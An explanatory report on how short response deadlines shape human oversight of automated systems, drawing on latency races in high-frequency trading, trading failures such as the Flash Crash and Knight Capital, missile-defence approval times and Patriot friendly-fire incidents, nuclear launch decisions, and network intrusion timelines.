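The anaesthetist chooses the target and the dose limits, manages the airway, and takes over when the reading is unreliable, for example when a surgical instrument interferes with the sensor. That role is harder to fill if the machine is meant to reduce the need for anaesthetists. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys, which American regulators approved in 2013, gave propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies without an anaesthetist at the bedside. It prompted patients to squeeze a handset, would not increase the dose if they failed to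 respond, and stopped the drug if their oxygen level fell too far. Regulators still required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available, and the company withdrew the machine in 2016 after poor sales.

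## High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading, firms' computers send and cancel huge numbers of orders, and a firm can lose money by being a few millionths of a second late. That deadline comes largely from the exchange's rules, whereas a hospital's rules can't change the few seconds available to respond to ventricular fibrillation.

### Stale quotes

Most exchanges keep an order book for each share, a list of offers to buy or sell that are waiting for someone to accept them. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is £10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.02. Both offers are for 1,000 shares and come from one market maker, a firm that earns money by always being ready to buy and sell. Whenever it buys a share and sells it on at these prices, it keeps the 2p difference, called the spread. If several firms offer the same price, the exchange serves the earliest offer first.

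Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.02 each when share-index futures jump in Chicago. Every well-equipped firm calculates that the share is now worth £10.06, so the offer is a stale quote. A rival that buys the shares before the market maker cancels gains about £40 at the market maker's expense, which is called latency arbitrage. All the firms have the same information, so the money goes to whoever acts on it first.

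If the market maker and four rivals are equally fast, the market maker cancels its quote in time after one price jump in five and loses £32 per jump on average. It earns half the spread, a penny a share, when it trades with ordinary investors, so it has to trade 3,200 shares with them to recover that loss. If jumps are frequent, it has to widen the spread, and the race makes trading more expensive for investors.

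### Counting the races

Standard order book records show only successful orders and cancellations, so they leave out the firms that lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to firms that had tried to buy, sell or cancel too late. The messages cover the shares of the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, over 43 trading days in 2015.

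The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages to act on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together, typically within 200 microseconds, that none could be a response to another. The fastest response to an exchange message in the data took 29 microseconds, about 8,000 times faster than a person's simple reaction.

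| Races in the 100 largest companies' shares | |
|---|---|
| Races per share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 microseconds |
| Total time spent in races, per share | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Part of trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

Coincidence explains very few of these races. If messages had arrived at random, only one to four pairs a day would have landed close enough together to look like a race. The margins are so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one, because the exchange's computers take slightly varying times to process messages.

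### The cost of the races

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would cost investors 17% less without these races. A rough version of the calculation uses round numbers for the 100 largest companies. Investors pay about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to trade, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. When a market maker's quote goes in a race, the price then moves about 5 basis points against it, so it loses about 2. Races account for 23% of the volume in an average share, and the market maker has to recover the loss from the other 77%:

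2 × 0.23 / 0.77 ≈ 0.6 basis points

Without races, competing market makers could cut the 3 basis points they charge by 0.6, a saving of 20%. Across all 350 companies, weighted by trading value, the saving is 17%. This estimate depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The saving is 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the same rate to share trading worldwide in 2018 gives $4.8 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate makes the large assumption that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where latency arbitrage is probably common too.

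Researchers elsewhere rarely get the data to check these estimates. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines transactions microseconds apart at CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Races are the leading explanation for this close timing, but the study could not confirm that explanation because CME's public data leave out failed attempts.

### Auctions instead of a race

Only trading firms racing to act on news first need share prices to respond within microseconds, and they need that speed because their rivals have it. People saving for retirement and companies raising money don't need it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace this race to two rules under which exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Even if every firm sees the news simultaneously and has identical equipment, one firm's order arrives first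 and gets the profitable trade.

Faster trading doesn't eliminate the profit from being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim studied price gaps between futures on the S&P 500, an American share index, and a fund that tracks the index. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Each firm had to keep spending on faster links to compete.

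One proposal is frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, orders at that price share the available quantity in proportion to their size, so arriving a microsecond earlier gains nothing.

In the earlier example, suppose a rival is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker. With an auction every tenth of a second, that advantage matters only if the news breaks in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Even then, the four rivals must bid against each other for the 1,000 shares. Each would pay almost £10.06, so the price rises to about that level and the market maker loses almost nothing.

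No firm can escape the deadline by choosing to be slow, but auctions like these would largely remove it for all of them.

### Objections to slower markets

Fast market makers say that their speed keeps spreads narrow. Aquilina and colleagues agree that computerised trading has made trading cheaper overall, but note that most of the fall in costs seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Firms were still competing over milliseconds around 2011, so most of the savings came before they competed over microseconds. The savings are therefore good evidence that automation lowers trading costs, but only weak evidence that gaining the last few microseconds lowers them further.

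Market makers also need speed to withdraw stale quotes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange helps market makers do this but also exposes them to more races. On balance, the faster exchange widens the spread only when news is frequent compared with ordinary investors' orders.

In London, being fast gave market makers only modest protection. They cancelled in time in about 10% of races, and firms taking the stale quote won the rest. The top six firms tried to cancel in 35% of the races over their own quotes, against 8% for everyone else. But when they did trade at a stale price, they lost nearly as much as other firms, 1.7 basis points compared with 1.9. With batch auctions, a market maker would only have to withdraw a quote before the next auction closed.

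Batching makes everyone wait for the next auction, and a trader who buys in one market to sell in another may complete only half the deal if the auctions close at different times. Intervals that are too short still give faster traders some advantage, while long ones delay trades and leave prices out of date. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) adds that fixed intervals may be inefficient when some participants' messages take much longer to arrive than others'. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines selling the right to go first, an alternative already in use on blockchains.

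Markets can evidently work despite some of these drawbacks. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In Europe, Cboe runs periodic auctions alongside its continuous market. Traders can still race each other in the continuous market, so this is a weak test of the proposal, and the 17% saving is still a prediction.

### The IEX speed bump

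IEX, an American exchange, has tried a different remedy. It sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil, so IEX's software can detect that a price is about to change and cancel or update a stale quote before orders trying to trade against it arrive. The delay alone would not stop the fastest firm from being first, because it holds up every order equally.

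In September 2025 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed IEX to use this design for options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a set price. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trader, challenged the decision in court, where its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The objection has some merit, because the software protects market makers' quotes and slows the firms that want to trade against them. But the court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported, and the options exchange opened on 2 October. IEX handles just over 4% of all American share trading, according to OCC (2026), which settles the options exchange's trades, so most share trading still happens without a speed bump.

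The court in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw) describes latency arbitrage as costing investors more than $5 billion a year. It treats this figure as an established loss, although the figure is an extrapolation from 43 days in London.

According to the opinion, market makers would still need computers to set prices even if markets were slowed to allow several seconds for each round of updates. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, and when one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of options.

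### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Regulators traced the fall to an investor's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

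Because the program tied its sales to trading volume, it sped up at the worst time. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume requires about 833,000 contracts of total trading, which takes 83 minutes at 10,000 contracts a minute but only 20 minutes at 42,000. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Misunderstood Finance's *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' lesson that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

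The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for most people to work out what had happened, but it interrupted the selling and gave buyers time to return.

The investor had no need to sell in 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price. The sale was not the only cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, stresses that bad news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders, including some that day, though experts disagree about how much those orders contributed.

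### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest American market makers, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software activated old code, which kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

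Knight's staff could not have approved trades at that rate, but 45 minutes was enough time for them to switch the system off. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, they tried to diagnose the problem while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

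Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but no software enforced it. Stopping the trading quickly required a machine, and a fixed rule that blocked new orders above the limit would have prevented most of the losses and let staff look for the fault without hurrying.

### Price swings too brief to follow

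Some disturbances end before a supervisor could notice them. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds.

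The count shows that nobody could have intervened during these swings, but it does not show that computers reacting to each other caused them. Golub, Keane and Poon studied similar episodes in 2012 and attributed most of them to a type of order that takes shares at several successive prices on one exchange without first checking for better prices elsewhere. A person could decide to send such an order. Because the swings were so short, most investors never traded at the extreme prices, though those who did could lose money.

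### Decisions that remain with people

People at trading firms still choose the strategies, set the risk limits, and decide when to switch a system off or back on. They can spend weeks testing a strategy and days debating how much the firm is willing to lose. A general-purpose AI model may help with that work, but it would be too slow to compete in a race, since even a half-second response would take at least 50,000 times as long as the usual winning margin. Firms that compete in these races build some of their trading rules directly into hardware to respond faster.

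Of the decisions listed here, only switching off can be urgent, and a market, unlike an aircraft, can stop mid-operation. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the regulators' report recommended no specific way to prevent another crash, but American exchanges have since adopted automatic pauses for individual shares. If a share's price is stuck at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading normally stops for five minutes. A fixed rule makes the fast decision to stop, and the pause gives traders enough time to check the news, correct a faulty program or decide to buy.

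Pauses give traders time to think, but they can also leave them with less price information. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, and some of those shares had stopped trading or had not yet opened.

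## Air and missile defence

Air defenders cannot pause an attack to look for a fault, as a stock exchange can by halting trading for five minutes. The attacker determines how long they have to respond, and can shorten that time by using faster or lower-flying weapons or by firing many at once. The time available to approve a shot ranges from a fraction of a second for a grenade to several minutes for an intercontinental missile.

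### Seconds left for approval

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. For a radar and a missile at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance in kilometres of about:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile at five metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it hits the ship after:

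27.6 km ÷ 0.3 km/s = 92 seconds

Suppose the ship's equipment takes 10 seconds to confirm the track, and an interceptor has to hit the missile at least five kilometres out. The interceptor needs 7 seconds to fly that far, and the missile would cover the last five kilometres in 17. That leaves 58 seconds for a person to approve the shot. Similar calculations with round figures for other threats give:

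| Threat | Detected at | Speed | Time to impact | Tracking and interception | Left for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade at a vehicle | 100 m | 250 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Mortar shell | 3 km | 200 m/s | 15 s | 9 s | 6 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 700 m/s | 39 s | 24 s | 15 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 1,500 m/s | 67 s | 44 s | 23 s |
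| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 s | 34 s | 58 s |
| Aircraft at medium height | 100 km | 250 m/s | 400 s | 94 s | 5 min |
| Intercontinental missile | 11,000 km | 4,600 m/s | 40 min | 26 min | 14 min |

Real weapons and sensors may differ from these figures by a factor of two or more. The row for short-range ballistic missiles assumes a defence like Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air-defence system. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) gives Patriot's radar a range of over 100 kilometres and reports that a launcher can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds. The intercontinental missile flies from North Korea to Boston, and its speed is an average over the whole flight. For aircraft, the window closes 15 kilometres away, where a pilot could release a bomb. An aircraft flying low behind hills may leave the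 defence only seconds.

A vehicle's crew has less time to stop a grenade than the 231 milliseconds a simple reaction takes, so they can only decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic protection. They might do so, for example, when no friendly soldiers are close enough for it to injure. With six seconds to stop a mortar shell, a crew can press a button but cannot check that no helicopter is in the line of fire, so they have to set safe zones in advance.

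In the longer windows, a prepared person can approve a shot if the information is already on the screen. Large attacks make this harder, but an operator who recognises a group of tracks as an attack can sometimes approve fire against all of them at once.

Waiting can also leave the defender no time for a second shot. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting the subsonic sea-skimming missile, and the crew takes five seconds to see whether the first one worked before firing another. With two shots, the ship has a 91% chance of stopping the missile, but the operator must approve the first within 41 seconds. An operator who takes 50 seconds has time for only one shot, and the chance of success falls to 70%. Against the supersonic missile, the ship has no time for a second attempt even if it fires the first interceptor automatically. It can fire two together instead, but this usually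 wastes one.

### Intercepting a missile during launch

An intercontinental missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. Destroying it then would also keep it from releasing decoys in space. But the defence has to work out where the missile is heading and get an interceptor to it before the warhead is moving fast enough to reach its target.

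The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates what it would take to intercept two types of North Korean missile, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. It defines "decision time" as any extra time, after the first estimate of the missile's path, to check whether the launch is real, what kind of missile it is, and how well the defence is working.

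| | Liquid fuel | Solid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Interceptor can be fired | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest interception to protect the continental United States | 260 s | 145 s |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 195 s | 100 s |
| Reach lost with 30 s of decision time | 120 km | 135 km |

The loss of reach applies to an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres per second. It would have to launch from a ship or drone 100 to 200 kilometres off the North Korean coast, depending on the range of North Korea's air defences.

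The effect of a 30-second decision time depends on the missile and its target. For a solid-fuelled missile heading for Boston from the launch site in the study, no safe position is close enough even if the interceptor fires immediately, so removing the person from the decision would gain nothing. For the same missile heading for Los Angeles, immediate firing leaves a very small usable area, and waiting 30 seconds eliminates it. Against a liquid-fuelled missile heading for Los Angeles, the defence would have some time to decide.

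Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of where to put ships and drones, but they circle the Earth, so most of them are too far from the target at any moment. The defence needs enough of them that one is always within reach.

| Minimum number in orbit | No decision time | 30 s of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
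| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The effect is larger for solid fuel because the interceptor already had so little time. Each interceptor covers a roughly circular area, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of its reach. An increase from 1,600 to 3,600 interceptors, or 2.25 times, corresponds to a reach one-third shorter, while the increase from 4,000 to 5,500 corresponds to one only about 15% shorter.

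All of these numbers are optimistic. The numbers for liquid-fuelled missiles are based on interception as late as 285 seconds after launch, which leaves Alaska and northern US cities undefended. Protecting them would take many more interceptors. The American Physical Society expects existing American defences against such missiles to remain weak for the next 15 years.

At an assumed $10 million per interceptor, allowing thirty seconds for human judgement would cost $1 billion when defending against a single liquid-fuelled missile and $20 billion against a single solid-fuelled one. Better sensors and machine learning might recover some of that time by estimating the missile's path sooner, but nobody has worked out how much.

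The break-even formula for the factory machine helps show what the money would buy. If a nuclear strike is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken interception, and a person would always be too late, automatic firing is the better choice when as few as one alarm in 1,000 is real. But if the mistaken target is a Russian or Chinese rocket, and shooting it down risks a nuclear war, the two errors might be equally bad. At least half the alarms would then have to be real to justify automatic firing. Even a correct interception could have terrible results, because the warhead might fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada.

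In thirty seconds, an officer could check a display but not consult a president. A government could deliberate for longer about when to allow automatic firing. It could allow it only during a crisis, for example, but would then have less protection from a surprise attack.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each track, checks for a friendly identification signal and recommends what to do, but fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

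John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and commanders would tolerate enormous risks. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and confusing signals. When the Army first fielded Patriot, crews were told not to use automatic mode.

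That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too complex and rushed for the semi-automatic mode of the time. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but the Army ignored it and instead reduced the crews' training and experience.

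During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system misclassified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so they could recheck targets before firing.

The precaution failed a few days later, when radar interference produced a false track that the computer identified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor homed in on a U.S. Navy F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained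 them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, but it excludes all the aircraft that Patriot units correctly left alone. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, so the two mistakes amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights. Over that many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier will eventually make a fatal mistake.

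A longer decision window might not have saved either aircraft, because a crew that believes the computer is always right would gain little from another 20 seconds. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crews hadn't learned this in training. Hawley blames rote drills and a culture of "trusting the system without question". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

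After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, although the system still has it. This suggests that the Army thinks an operator can approve interceptions in time, at least when the computer has done the tracking and identification. The Army's decision doesn't show that approval would work against dozens of missiles at once. Hawley supports a high level of automation against saturation attacks, where operators who check every shot could be overwhelmed. He wants better-trained crews who know when to distrust the computer.

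### Friendly fire when people decide

People also shoot down the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter and believed it was descending, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch, and the captain himself decided to fire.

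On the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the U.S. command in the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many took to mean a ground-based system such as Patriot. But TWZ, a military news site, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot down all three.

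Video seems to support the newspaper's account. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage, probably genuine, of a Kuwaiti fighter within visual range of the aircraft it attacked. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental shot was conceivable but three were not. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) notes that the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter shooting down all three aircraft remained uncorroborated. If that account is right, a human pilot at close range misidentified, or at least wrongly attacked, three friendly aircraft in succession.

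In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one U.S. Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship missile. The ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was failing, and the people on watch didn't know. Its data link to other units was also unreliable. The crew ignored or didn't hear others' calls to cease fire.

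The Navy blamed the captain's decision to fire but acknowledged that he had a poor picture of what was happening and that his team couldn't help him improve it. His approval was a weak safeguard because he relied on the same faulty information that had produced the mistake. An independent source, such as a working data link or a call to the aircraft carrier, might have helped more than a few extra seconds would have.

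Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that the pilot of an American F-16 ejected on 4 December after another American aircraft targeted the jet by mistake. The preliminary findings don't explain how the second aircraft selected its target, so this more recent case is still too unclear to count for either side.

These cases show that human approval doesn't always prevent misidentification. They can't show whether people make such mistakes more or less often than machines, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each correctly spared under similar conditions.

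### Directive 3000.09

American policy already accounts for cases in which there is too little time for human approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons exempts some supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks from an extra review by senior officials. The exemption covers only defences that select objects, such as missiles, as targets.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can include deciding where, when and why to switch a weapon on, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. For weapons that need the extra review, three senior officials must approve development and three must approve fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military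 need.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

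Supporters of faster approval can argue that rivals are developing autonomous weapons and that cheap drones are arriving in greater numbers than existing defences can handle. A year-long review may leave soldiers without protection they need now. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defense secretary in a letter that faster fielding could endanger American and allied forces if it shortens testing or limits the judgement of commanders and operators.

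How quickly a weapon must fire doesn't determine how quickly it should be fielded. A weapon that must fire within two seconds can still spend two years in testing, and testing arguably matters more for such a weapon because nobody will be able to correct it in use. The short time available in an engagement is therefore a reason to let a defence fire without human approval, but it doesn't justify shortening the tests, though a shortage of defences might.

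Another problem, raised in Just Security, is that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The Army could, for example, return Patriot to automatic mode without building anything new. A commander might do so during a large attack, when crews have the least time to notice a mistake.

### The 90-second scenario and a five-second minimum

Missile defence also became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In December 2025, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, what the company would do if hypersonic missiles were approaching the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. The Pentagon has said there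 would be 90 seconds to respond in such a scenario.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that people familiar with the administration say Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during a missile attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of Anthropic's proposed contract allowed missile defence. Other people familiar with Anthropic's view described the offer as a missile-defence exception to the company's ban.

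Nobody should have to phone a supplier for permission during a missile attack, and a contract can settle months earlier which uses are allowed. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the military can't run operations through exceptions. The objection has some force because a list of permitted uses may leave out an emergency that nobody foresaw. But it concerns who should set the limits in advance, and it would apply equally to a weapon that took an hour to fire.

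The scenario also doesn't show that an AI model should fire without approval. Ninety seconds is longer than most of the approval times in the table, and a trained operator could approve a recommended shot in that time. A person may well be unable to work out which of many objects are warheads that quickly, but a machine could do that part and leave the final approval to a person, as Patriot's semi-automatic mode does. A general-purpose model that takes a minute to answer might be too slow to help.

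The five-second minimum for lethal decisions proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation includes exemptions, which are necessary because a five-second wait would make it impossible to stop a rocket-propelled grenade and would use up nearly all the time available against a mortar shell. The minimum would be easier to meet against the slower threats in the table.

An exemption for weapons that fire only at munitions would cover these cases and rarely put people at risk. But it would not have protected the Tornado's crew, because Patriot's computer had classified their aircraft as a missile. The exemption would need to depend on how reliably a weapon can tell munitions from aircraft, as well as on what it is meant to hit.

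Five seconds is also less than drivers needed just to work out where nearby cars were. An operator could spend the five seconds waiting for a button to become active and then press it without thinking. The rule makes more sense as a minimum than as evidence of a considered decision. It may matter most in offensive operations, such as strikes on ground targets from machine-generated lists, where often no incoming weapon sets a deadline.

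### Nuclear retaliation

A president who learns of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Officers must first confirm the warning and reach the president, and crews need time to launch after the decision. Estimates of the time left to decide often range from six to ten minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

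The flight time of incoming missiles sets a deadline only if the president wants to launch before they land. The main reason to launch that early is that the incoming missiles could destroy the roughly 400 American missiles in underground silos. American submarines carry about half of the country's deployed nuclear warheads and are very hard to find at sea. Their crews could retaliate hours or days later, once it was clear whether the attack was real.

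Supporters of keeping the option to launch early argue that it discourages an enemy from attacking the silos. They also worry that an attack could kill the president or cut communications before anyone ordered a launch. More survivable communications and a clear line of succession would reduce that danger and allow more time to decide. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans but keep the ability to do it.

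The extra time is valuable because alarms can be false. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide, but he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported it as a false alarm. He was right, and the apparent cause was sunlight reflected from clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile launches. A faster automatic response would have left him no time to question the warning.

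Britain has less need to hurry because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarines' commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister can take days to decide on those instructions. A commander who has lost contact with London also has time to check whether the government still exists before opening the letter.

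## Responding to network intrusions

A network intrusion usually goes through several stages, and defenders may be able to stop it at any of them, whereas missile defenders face a single deadline. The intruder first gets into one computer, then moves to others in search of valuable data and more powerful accounts. Criminal groups typically steal the data, encrypt it so the owner can't use it, or both, and then demand money. The victim has to discover the intrusion, shut the intruder out and repair the damage.

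### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their first move to another computer. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*.

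These figures come from CrowdStrike's proprietary data, so outsiders can't check them. They also leave out intruders who never got past the first computer. Defenders are more likely to catch a slow intruder at that stage than a fast one, so the average is probably shorter than it would be if nobody intervened. CrowdStrike sells automated protection, so it benefits when customers believe that people respond too slowly.

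An intruder on two computers is harder to remove than an intruder on one, but may not have taken anything yet, so a breakout is also not irreversible harm. Two other security companies have measured later stages. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises a year of investigations by Google's Mandiant. Both companies report dwell time, the time an intruder stays unnoticed.

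| Time from entry to | Typical figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Second computer | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike |
| Attempt on the server that controls accounts | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos |
| Theft of data | 79 hours | Sophos |
| Discovery, mostly smaller organisations | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
| Discovery, all Mandiant cases | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |
| Discovery, espionage only | 122 days (median) | Kutscher |

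Intruders can get in within seconds, because most of those in Sophos' cases used stolen or guessed passwords or exploited similar failures of identity checks. Recovery can take months, as it did for Ireland's health service, which needed about four months to restore its systems after a ransomware attack in May 2021.

In Sophos' cases, victims typically had more than three days to prevent data theft, but detected the attack nearly two hours after the theft. Some thefts start much sooner, and CrowdStrike reports one that began within four minutes of entry. A short dwell time, the time from entry to detection, isn't always a sign of good defence, because victims may detect the intrusion only when they receive a ransom note.

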